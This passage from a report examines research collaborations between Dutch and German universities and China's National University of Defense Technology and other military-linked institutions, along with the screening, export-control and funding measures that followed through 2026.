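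TU Delft had 125 of the Dutch papers, the University of Amsterdam 93, Leiden 37 and Eindhoven 21, according to *China’s army acquires knowledge here, research journalists say* in Cursor, Eindhoven's university newspaper. Together these make 276, almost the national total, although papers with authors at two Dutch universities may appear twice.

Amsterdam's second place is surprising for a university without an engineering faculty. Large physics or astronomy collaborations, whose papers can have hundreds of authors, might inflate its figure or Leiden's. But both universities also have computer scientists, and NUDT's strength in computing could explain the figures equally well. The published totals are not broken down by field or number of authors, so the reason is unclear. Excluding papers with more than 15 authors, as Stoff and colleagues did in their American count, would have kept large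 collaborations from inflating the totals.

Eindhoven's spokesperson, Ivo Jongsma, replied that the research behind its papers predated current policies and that such joint publications would now be impossible. Other Dutch universities told the broadcaster RTL Nieuws that they valued academic freedom but had become more alert to leaks of knowledge in recent years.

In a follow-up article, Follow the Money examined civilian Chinese universities that do work for the army. It found that Dutch researchers had carried out many hundreds of studies with them in the previous seven years, according to a summary by HCSS. One study concerned drone boats, which HCSS analyst Paul Verhagen said can be hard to detect, or can attack in numbers too large for a defence to stop them all. He added that research on anything that flies, sails or drives could be useful to the Chinese forces. The follow-up supports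 Verbraeck's warning that avoiding military universities does not keep knowledge from the army. But Verhagen's description would cover most of robotics, and a government could hardly restrict all of it.

### Advice instead of obligations

Joris Teer, another HCSS analyst, wanted universities and companies to report any collaboration with Chinese partners in sensitive fields, including doctoral students' work, and the government to have the right to refuse it. In May 2022, the month of the European count, the new education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, rejected mandatory disclosure. He thought each institution should weigh the opportunities and risks of its own partnerships, Delta reported. Without a reporting duty, the government had to rely on journalists and occasional surveys to learn who was working with whom.

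Dijkgraaf preferred guidance. The government had opened an advice desk for what the Dutch call "knowledge security" at the start of 2022, and had drawn up national guidelines with the universities. Cursor noted that the guidelines barely mentioned China. TU Delft had appointed a senior policy adviser on China in 2019 and later designed its "China Tools", which help academics decide whether to work with a Chinese partner.

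In July 2022 Dijkgraaf told parliament that he could not rule out that Dutch universities had shared militarily relevant technology with NUDT. He had asked every institution to carry out a broad risk analysis, and an external audit would check whether they had all adopted the guidelines (Tweede Kamer, 2022).

In May 2023 Utrecht University stopped interviewing applicants who depended on CSC grants, partly because the €1,350 a month was far below the Dutch minimum wage, and Dijkgraaf announced an investigation (DutchNews.nl, 2023). The Clingendael Institute delivered a report on CSC-funded doctoral candidates in February 2024. By the end of 2025, Dutch universities had cancelled or were reviewing most of their CSC agreements. This is probably the most tangible change in the Netherlands, since it affects the main route by which NUDT graduates reached Delft.

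Other contacts continued. In June 2024, *162 people at TU/e have ties to (very) high-risk universities in China*, an article in Eindhoven's university newspaper Cursor, counted the staff and students with such ties. In the article, Leiden researcher Wits cited Follow the Money's findings as an example of what happens when governments leave the matter to universities.

### The screening law

Van Engelshoven's framework for risky fields was supposed to take effect in 2023 at the earliest. It became a bill only in April 2025, when the government opened it to public consultation. The bill covered fields such as AI, quantum technology, nuclear technology, biotechnology and microchips, according to Security Management's *Screening voor wetenschappers die met sensitieve kennis willen werken*. Pascoe (2026) reported in *Plan to screen students working with "sensitive tech" scrapped* that the government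 would have vetted about 8,000 people a year, including master's students.

Dutch universities called this bill unworkable, ineffective and disproportionate, though they did not oppose screening in principle. In June 2026 a later education minister, Rianne Letschert, dropped the plan as unrealistic, according to NL Times' *Minister scraps proposal for extensive screening of foreign researchers* (2026). In October Letschert confirmed in the Dutch government's *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026) that broad screening had failed the tests of effectiveness, feasibility and proportionality, and that officials were now studying a narrow version. That version might leave out students and name fewer sensitive fields, according to Vox magazine's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026).

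The Netherlands therefore still has no screening law in December 2026, and universities do the checking themselves. RAND Europe, a research institute, warned in November that they cannot do it alone. Its study for the education ministry found that they lack the expertise and that applicants can easily doctor their CVs, Bergshoeff (2026) reported in *Kennisveiligheid*. The finding is awkward for the government, which abandoned its own checks in June partly because they would not work well enough. A narrow law might at least catch the easiest cases, such as a researcher who openly lists NUDT as an employer.

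### Dutch ties in 2025

CEIAS's *The Netherlands* (2025), by Sense Hofstede, gives a broader picture of the remaining ties, using open sources and records that Follow the Money obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Hofstede counted almost 500 ties between Dutch and Chinese institutions. About 40 per cent involved universities linked to the PLA, and half of those carried a high or very high risk rating. These nearly 100 higher-risk ties are about as many as CEIAS recorded in Britain, but they make up roughly 20 per cent of the Dutch total, compared with 9.4 per cent of the British total. Differences in the available records may explain part of this gap.

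These ties vary in kind and some have ended, so the figures cannot be compared with the 288 joint papers. The PLA-linked universities also include civilian ones. Delft, for example, cooperates or has cooperated with four of the Seven Sons of National Defence, and Groningen has an agreement with one of them, the Beijing Institute of Technology, for a joint laboratory on intelligent systems and control. Agriculture was the most common of the study's priority areas, and there was little sharing in the other sensitive areas.

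In one of Hofstede's cases, the Dutch defence ministry supplied NATO bullets to researchers in Eindhoven who were studying armoured concrete. Press reports in 2022 had listed the project among those with links to the Chinese military. If the ministry did not spot the problem, individual professors could hardly have been expected to.

Hofstede considers the Dutch approach relatively advanced and thinks other European countries can learn from it. But it depends on voluntary cooperation, and many academics resent the existing measures. Hofstede still expected government screening under a new law, which Letschert dropped six months later.

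### European Union measures

The EU's dual-use regulation also applies to exchanges of scientific knowledge, so universities sometimes need an export licence, but much research in sensitive fields falls outside it. The EU has also funded some risky projects. In *Despite risks, EU continues to fund research with Chinese military-linked universities*, Matthews and Hudson found five ongoing staff-exchange projects that included members of the Seven Sons. Two of the projects were on using drones to network driverless cars. The Chinese partners brought their own money but could share in the research. In May 2024 the Council of the European Union made a non-binding recommendation that member states help universities assess such risks.

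## CORRECTIV and its partners: joint papers with German institutions

The European count included 349 joint papers with German institutions. CORRECTIV worked on the German part with DW, the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the public radio station Deutschlandfunk. As Delta had done in the Netherlands, they asked outside experts whether particular papers could have a military use.

According to DW, at least 230 of the papers involved NUDT. The partners identified several of these, all from the previous five years, as potentially problematic. The German co-authors worked at the University of Bonn, the University of Stuttgart and the Fraunhofer Society, a large applied research organisation.

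DW published neither the titles nor the authors' names. It wanted to protect the scientists from retribution, and thought it wrong to single out individuals when so many others across Europe had done the same. This was probably the right decision, but readers cannot check the experts' opinions against the papers. DW also did not say which paper came from which institution, or how many of the 230 the team had read. Readers therefore cannot tell from the selection how common such research was, although DW thought the data very likely contained more such papers.

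### What the experts thought of the papers

The clearest case was a paper on tracking groups of people. Tracking software usually finds each person in one video frame and then identifies the same person in the next, which is difficult when people walk in front of one another. Treating people who move together as a group helps because the group's path suggests where a hidden member will reappear. Such software could help prevent crushes at a railway station, but police could also use it for surveillance. One researcher said that a reader would "have to make a real effort not to see" the dual use, and could not rule out that China would use the software to track Uyghurs. The NUDT co-author had won numerous military awards before the paper appeared, which shows the co-author's standing with the army but not their aims for this project.

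The experts were less sure about a paper on estimating depth, the distance to the objects in a picture. With two cameras side by side, a computer can calculate depth from how much an object shifts between the two pictures, since near objects shift more than distant ones. With only one picture, a neural network has to estimate it from cues such as size and perspective. One expert could imagine an adversary needing this method to get depth from low-quality images, but thought it could also help outsiders confirm the existence of secret sites in repressive states. The expert found the balance of risks and benefits unclear, as it probably is for much of computer vision.

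In a summary of the investigation, DW also mentioned research that could improve robot navigation. A mobile robot has to map its surroundings and locate itself on the map, usually with cameras or laser scanners. Warehouse robots need this ability, and so do military vehicles when an enemy jams satellite signals. The partners published no expert opinion on this example. It may be the depth paper described differently, since a robot needs to know how far away obstacles are.

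The fourth subject, encrypted quantum communication, was the furthest from practical use. In the best-known method, the sender transmits a random key as single particles of light. An eavesdropper cannot measure the particles without disturbing some of them, so the two sides compare a sample of the key and discard the whole key if they find too many errors. Otherwise, they use the rest of the key to encrypt their message. Several experts agreed that the field was at a very early stage but that armed forces might eventually protect their communications this way.

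None of the experts DW quoted claimed that NUDT had put any of these results to military use.

### The export rules and the institutions' replies

In Germany, researchers decide whether their own work has a dual-use application. If they think it does, they need an export licence from the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) to publish jointly with scientists outside the European Union or to give a guest lecture abroad. The university also has to supply an end-use certificate attesting that the use will be purely civilian. One export control officer told DW that whether the certificate amounts to much "is another matter". A German university can do little to check what happens to its results in Changsha, and a promise of purely civilian use from the National University of Defense Technology would be hard to believe, because that university exists to serve the army.

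Basic research is exempt. "Anything goes," another officer said. The reasoning is that restrictions would hold back science without clearly improving security. Joske objected that the line between basic and applied research is often blurred. A team may develop algorithms for coordinating groups of objects one year, and someone may apply them to military drone swarms the next. Because the exemption depends on the German researchers' intentions, it doesn't account for the risk posed by what their partners intend.

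Bonn had known of the Chinese researcher's connections to NUDT, but saw no possible dual use in the work. Stuttgart also denied that its paper was a dual-use case and said that NUDT was not "directly" involved. Fraunhofer did not comment on the specific paper. A spokesman for a university that DW did not name knew of no "contractually agreed research cooperation" with NUDT, and saw no reason to apply for a licence because the paper was basic research.

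The licence requirement can apply to a joint publication even without a contract between the universities. "Not directly involved" might mean that the Chinese author was working in Germany at the time and merely kept an NUDT affiliation. That would fairly describe how the paper came about, but it would not show where the author took the knowledge afterwards.

The universities' best legal defence is that the papers were basic research. If that classification is correct, they needed no licence, even for results that an army might one day use. The defence is harder to accept for software that tracks groups of people, which already sounds like an application. Fraunhofer might also find the exemption harder to claim, because it mainly does applied research. The partners asked BAFA whether it had licensed any of the papers, but it declined to comment on individual cases. The partners published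 no evidence that any of the institutions had broken the law.

A computer scientist interviewed by DW in a small university town had supervised a doctoral student who had previously studied at NUDT and took a job there after returning to China. The professor had never given the military affiliation much thought, and conceded only when pressed that the research might have defence applications. The former student was no longer allowed to discuss their work. Self-assessment is weak because it relies on the supervisor to raise such questions, and it will miss a case like this.

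Didi Kirsten Tatlow, a journalist who co-edited a book on China's acquisition of foreign technology, was among those who called for stricter controls in dual-use fields and for background checks like those Germany already runs on Iranian researchers. Tatlow did not want to end all cooperation. Security sources told DW that in 2020 the Foreign Ministry had begun to look more closely at visa applications from visiting Chinese researchers.

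### Careers after Germany

DW's *How a Humboldt fellow joined China's military commission* (2022) describes how the partners also identified 80 scientists who had returned to China after spending an extended period in Germany during the previous ten years. A research centre at Georgetown University in Washington helped them. They analysed 26 "particularly striking" profiles. All 26 scientists now worked at elite universities with close ties to the military. Twenty-two had returned through the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese programme that uses large budgets and modern laboratories to attract scientists from abroad. Twelve had held fellowships from the Humboldt Foundation, which distributes German state money to outstanding researchers.

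The partners chose the most striking profiles, so the figure of 12 out of 26 does not measure how often Humboldt fellows go on to work for the Chinese military. DW put the number of Chinese researchers in Germany at about 60,000 and accepted that the vast majority simply wanted to study.

One former fellow, a chemist who had worked in Berlin, joined an expert group on military materials under the Central Military Commission. An engineer who had done doctoral research at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) was working on heat protection for hypersonic aircraft, funded by the same commission. In 2019 the engineer told a Chinese newspaper that they hoped to train more people for the defence industry. A Munich professor still in contact with the engineer had not known about the military connections, and said their joint work had concerned only civilian uses of combustion.

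These cases show a benefit to the Chinese military more directly than a joint paper can, because the scientists' later roles are known. It is harder to judge how much of their expertise came from Germany. None of the four careers DW described in detail involved a post at NUDT.

Enno Aufderheide, the Humboldt Foundation's secretary general, admitted that such cases were not in Germany's interest but believed that Germany would lose more than China by ending the exchange. Katja Becker, president of the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public research funder, said that ethics committees and BAFA thoroughly examined critical dual-use projects. That is too optimistic, since BAFA may never hear of a project if the researchers see no dual use in it. Becker also stressed that the DFG does not fund military research, but DW pointed out that DFG money had gone to the laboratory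 of a German scientist working with colleagues from NUDT. Both statements can be true, because the DFG's rule concerns the purpose of the research and not the partner's employer.

### Why other counts are higher

CRSI, the American non-profit that later counted US papers with Chinese defence laboratories, published a study of Germany in 2023. It found 835 joint papers from 2016 to May 2022, more than twice the 349 that the journalists had found across about 22 years of publications.

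The main reason is probably the choice of Chinese institutions. The journalists required a direct link to a Chinese army institute. CRSI included institutions linked to the PLA "and other military institutes", according to Research Professional News' *“Alarmingly widespread” collaborations may have used public funding in contravention of guidelines*. A defence laboratory at a civilian university might meet CRSI's definition but not the journalists'. CRSI may also have searched for more of the English names under which such laboratories publish. Newsweek's *How U.S. Scientists are Collaborating with China's Military* describes all 835 papers as work with the PLA, which seems too narrow. It adds that some also had authors from other allied countries.

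In a separate count of AI research, the Berlin China think tank MERICS found 1,081 papers that researchers in Europe had written with NUDT between 2017 and 2022 (Arcesati, Chang and colleagues, 2023, *AI Entanglements*). German institutions took part in 138 of them, about 3 per cent of all German-Chinese AI papers in the data. Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, published 259 AI papers with German institutions, almost twice as many as NUDT.

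| Count | Period | Papers included | Papers with Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORRECTIV and partners | 2000 to early 2022 | NUDT, all fields | at least 230 |
| CORRECTIV and partners | 2000 to 2022 | Chinese military institutions, all fields | at least 349 |
| CRSI | 2016 to May 2022 | PLA-linked and other military institutes | 835 |
| MERICS | 2017 to 2022 | NUDT, AI only | 138 |

The MERICS figure suggests that the journalists' search was cautious, since AI papers from six years are unlikely to make up well over half of all joint German-NUDT papers since 2000. However, MERICS defined AI broadly. Arcesati and colleagues searched the OpenAlex database for a long list of keywords, including "algorithm", and then applied the database's own AI filter. They excluded papers with more than 20 authors, so large physics collaborations cannot explain the total.

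Their German example with NUDT is a 2022 paper with the Technical University of Berlin on detecting anomalies in performance indicators. Such software monitors measurements, such as a website's response time, and flags values that depart from the usual pattern. The paper combined several detectors to reduce the effect of any one detector's mistakes. Arcesati and colleagues listed it under cybersecurity and cyber operations because of its keywords and NUDT's role in that field. But any company with a data centre can use this kind of monitoring, and its military value seems slight.

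NUDT's papers with other European institutions varied in how clearly they served a military purpose. The purpose is obvious in two of them. One, with Salamanca, concerned terminal guidance, which steers a missile in the last stage of its flight, and listed a Chinese missile academy among its affiliations. The other, with the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, was about predicting connections within a military organisation. A third paper, with Leiden, was about transferring clothes from one person's photograph to another's. MERICS included it because similar image generation could help make fakes for information operations, which is a fairly remote use of the technique.

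The German armed forces' university in Munich also appeared in the data. In 2022, one of its researchers wrote a paper with the PLA Information Engineering University on extracting buildings from satellite and aerial images. Arcesati and colleagues connected this work to automated targeting.

### What universities changed

In 2023, CORRECTIV and DW came across NUDT again, in the preamble to a 2017 contract between Heidelberg University and the University of Science and Technology of China. The two universities had planned a joint quantum research centre, which never opened. Heidelberg replied that NUDT had played "no role" in the planning, but that the university would not sign such an agreement today, according to DW's *China's quantum leap* (2023). In early 2022, Heidelberg set up an export control unit that checks all international research projects for dual-use applications, so individual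 researchers no longer decide alone.

CORRECTIV also reported in 2023 that holders of CSC scholarships had to sign contracts pledging loyalty to the Communist Party. The University of Erlangen-Nuremberg then became the first German institution to suspend the programme, according to Eckert and Hock's *The Munich Professor Accused of Espionage*. The pledge gives the Chinese state leverage over people who may later work at NUDT or another military university, though it does not make them spies. In June 2024 CORRECTIV described ties between professors at RWTH Aachen and military-affiliated institutions in China. The university replied that the cases were outdated and that it had changed its reviews, according to Table.Media's *University RWTH Aachen* (2024).

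Eckert and Hock's article, which CORRECTIV published in May 2025, was mainly about a Munich professor with a first degree from NUDT. The German Aerospace Center had dismissed the professor in 2022 on suspicion of espionage, and the professor's suit against the dismissal ended in a settlement in February 2025. The professor denied the suspicion, which remained unproven, and no prosecutor had brought a charge by the time the article appeared.

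TUM told CORRECTIV that since 2024 its policy has been to avoid research projects and partnerships with military-affiliated universities in China. This rules out new projects with NUDT, though TUM still employs researchers with CSC scholarships. TU Chemnitz offers its staff a non-binding questionnaire and advises them to research a partner's military ties. GSI, a heavy-ion research centre in Darmstadt, has carried out security checks on its collaborations since the end of 2022.

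### From raising awareness to a national platform

In 2022 the federal research ministry limited its role to "raising awareness". Jens Brandenburg, then a junior minister there, told DW that universities choose their own partners because the constitution protects freedom of research. He rejected red lines, which Kai Gehring, the Green chairman of the Bundestag's research committee, wanted for Chinese military institutions. Mareike Ohlberg of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, would have ruled out all cooperation with institutions that report directly to the military. That rule would cover NUDT but not most Chinese universities.

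The ministry has run information events on China since 2020, and by March 2026 it had held more than 80 for over 6,000 people. Advice can work, but only if someone notices the problem in time. Arcesati and colleagues describe a European mathematician working on target recognition who was about to invite a Chinese researcher who worked on killer drones, but dropped the plan after a security warning.

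An attempt at firmer arrangements stalled in 2025 when Germany's main science organisations refused to sign the ministry's draft memorandum on research security, according to a July report in a trade newsletter that a Bundestag paper cites. Among other things, they disagreed with the ministry about a proposed national platform. In December the two sides and the federal states agreed to create it. The platform is supposed to help institutions weigh the risks of their projects and to analyse threats to German research as a whole. Science and politics have equal weight on its steering committee, according to the Wissenschaftsrat (2025), the council that advises German governments on science. The ministry intends to fund the platform until 2029, according to its outline, BMFTR (2025).

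The EU adopted stricter rules in the same month. Its research programme, Horizon Europe, now bars Chinese institutions from many projects in health, security, digital technology and space, and excludes universities under China's industry ministry entirely. The second rule covers the Seven Sons but not NUDT. Germany voted for the restrictions, but in the Bundestag's *Forschungssicherheit und wissenschaftliche Kooperationen mit China* (2026), the government declined to apply the same exclusions to its national funding and said it would continue to decide case by case.

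In that March 2026 answer, four years after the journalists' count, the government also admitted that it has no central figures on German-Chinese cooperation in sensitive fields. It has no complete list of the projects with dual-use risks that it funds, and does not know how many CSC scholars are in Germany. The defence ministry pays for a yearly exchange between German military academics and China's National Defence University, which is separate from NUDT.

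In May 2026, police in Munich arrested two Germans on suspicion of working for a Chinese intelligence service. Prosecutors allege that the pair hid their identities to obtain research on aerospace, computing and AI with military uses. Green MPs then asked 22 questions about the case and the National Platform for Research Security, but the government classified all its answers (Bundestag, *Umsetzungsstand der Nationalen Plattform für Forschungssicherheit und Sicherheitsanforderungen im deutschen Wissenschaftssystem*, 2026). The platform's steering committee has since met for the first time, and the Wissenschaftsrat (2026) has taken over its service office, which the original plan had placed under the ministry. The platform should be fully operational in January 2027.

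In *Europe's research dilemma*, a 2026 MERICS commentary, Junusova and Hmaidi wrote that Germany had "done little" compared with the Netherlands. They want institutions to examine the technology in each project as well as the partner, because most Chinese research organisations now have some tie to the military or security services. Checking the partner would be enough in NUDT's case, but Germany still leaves that check to the universities.
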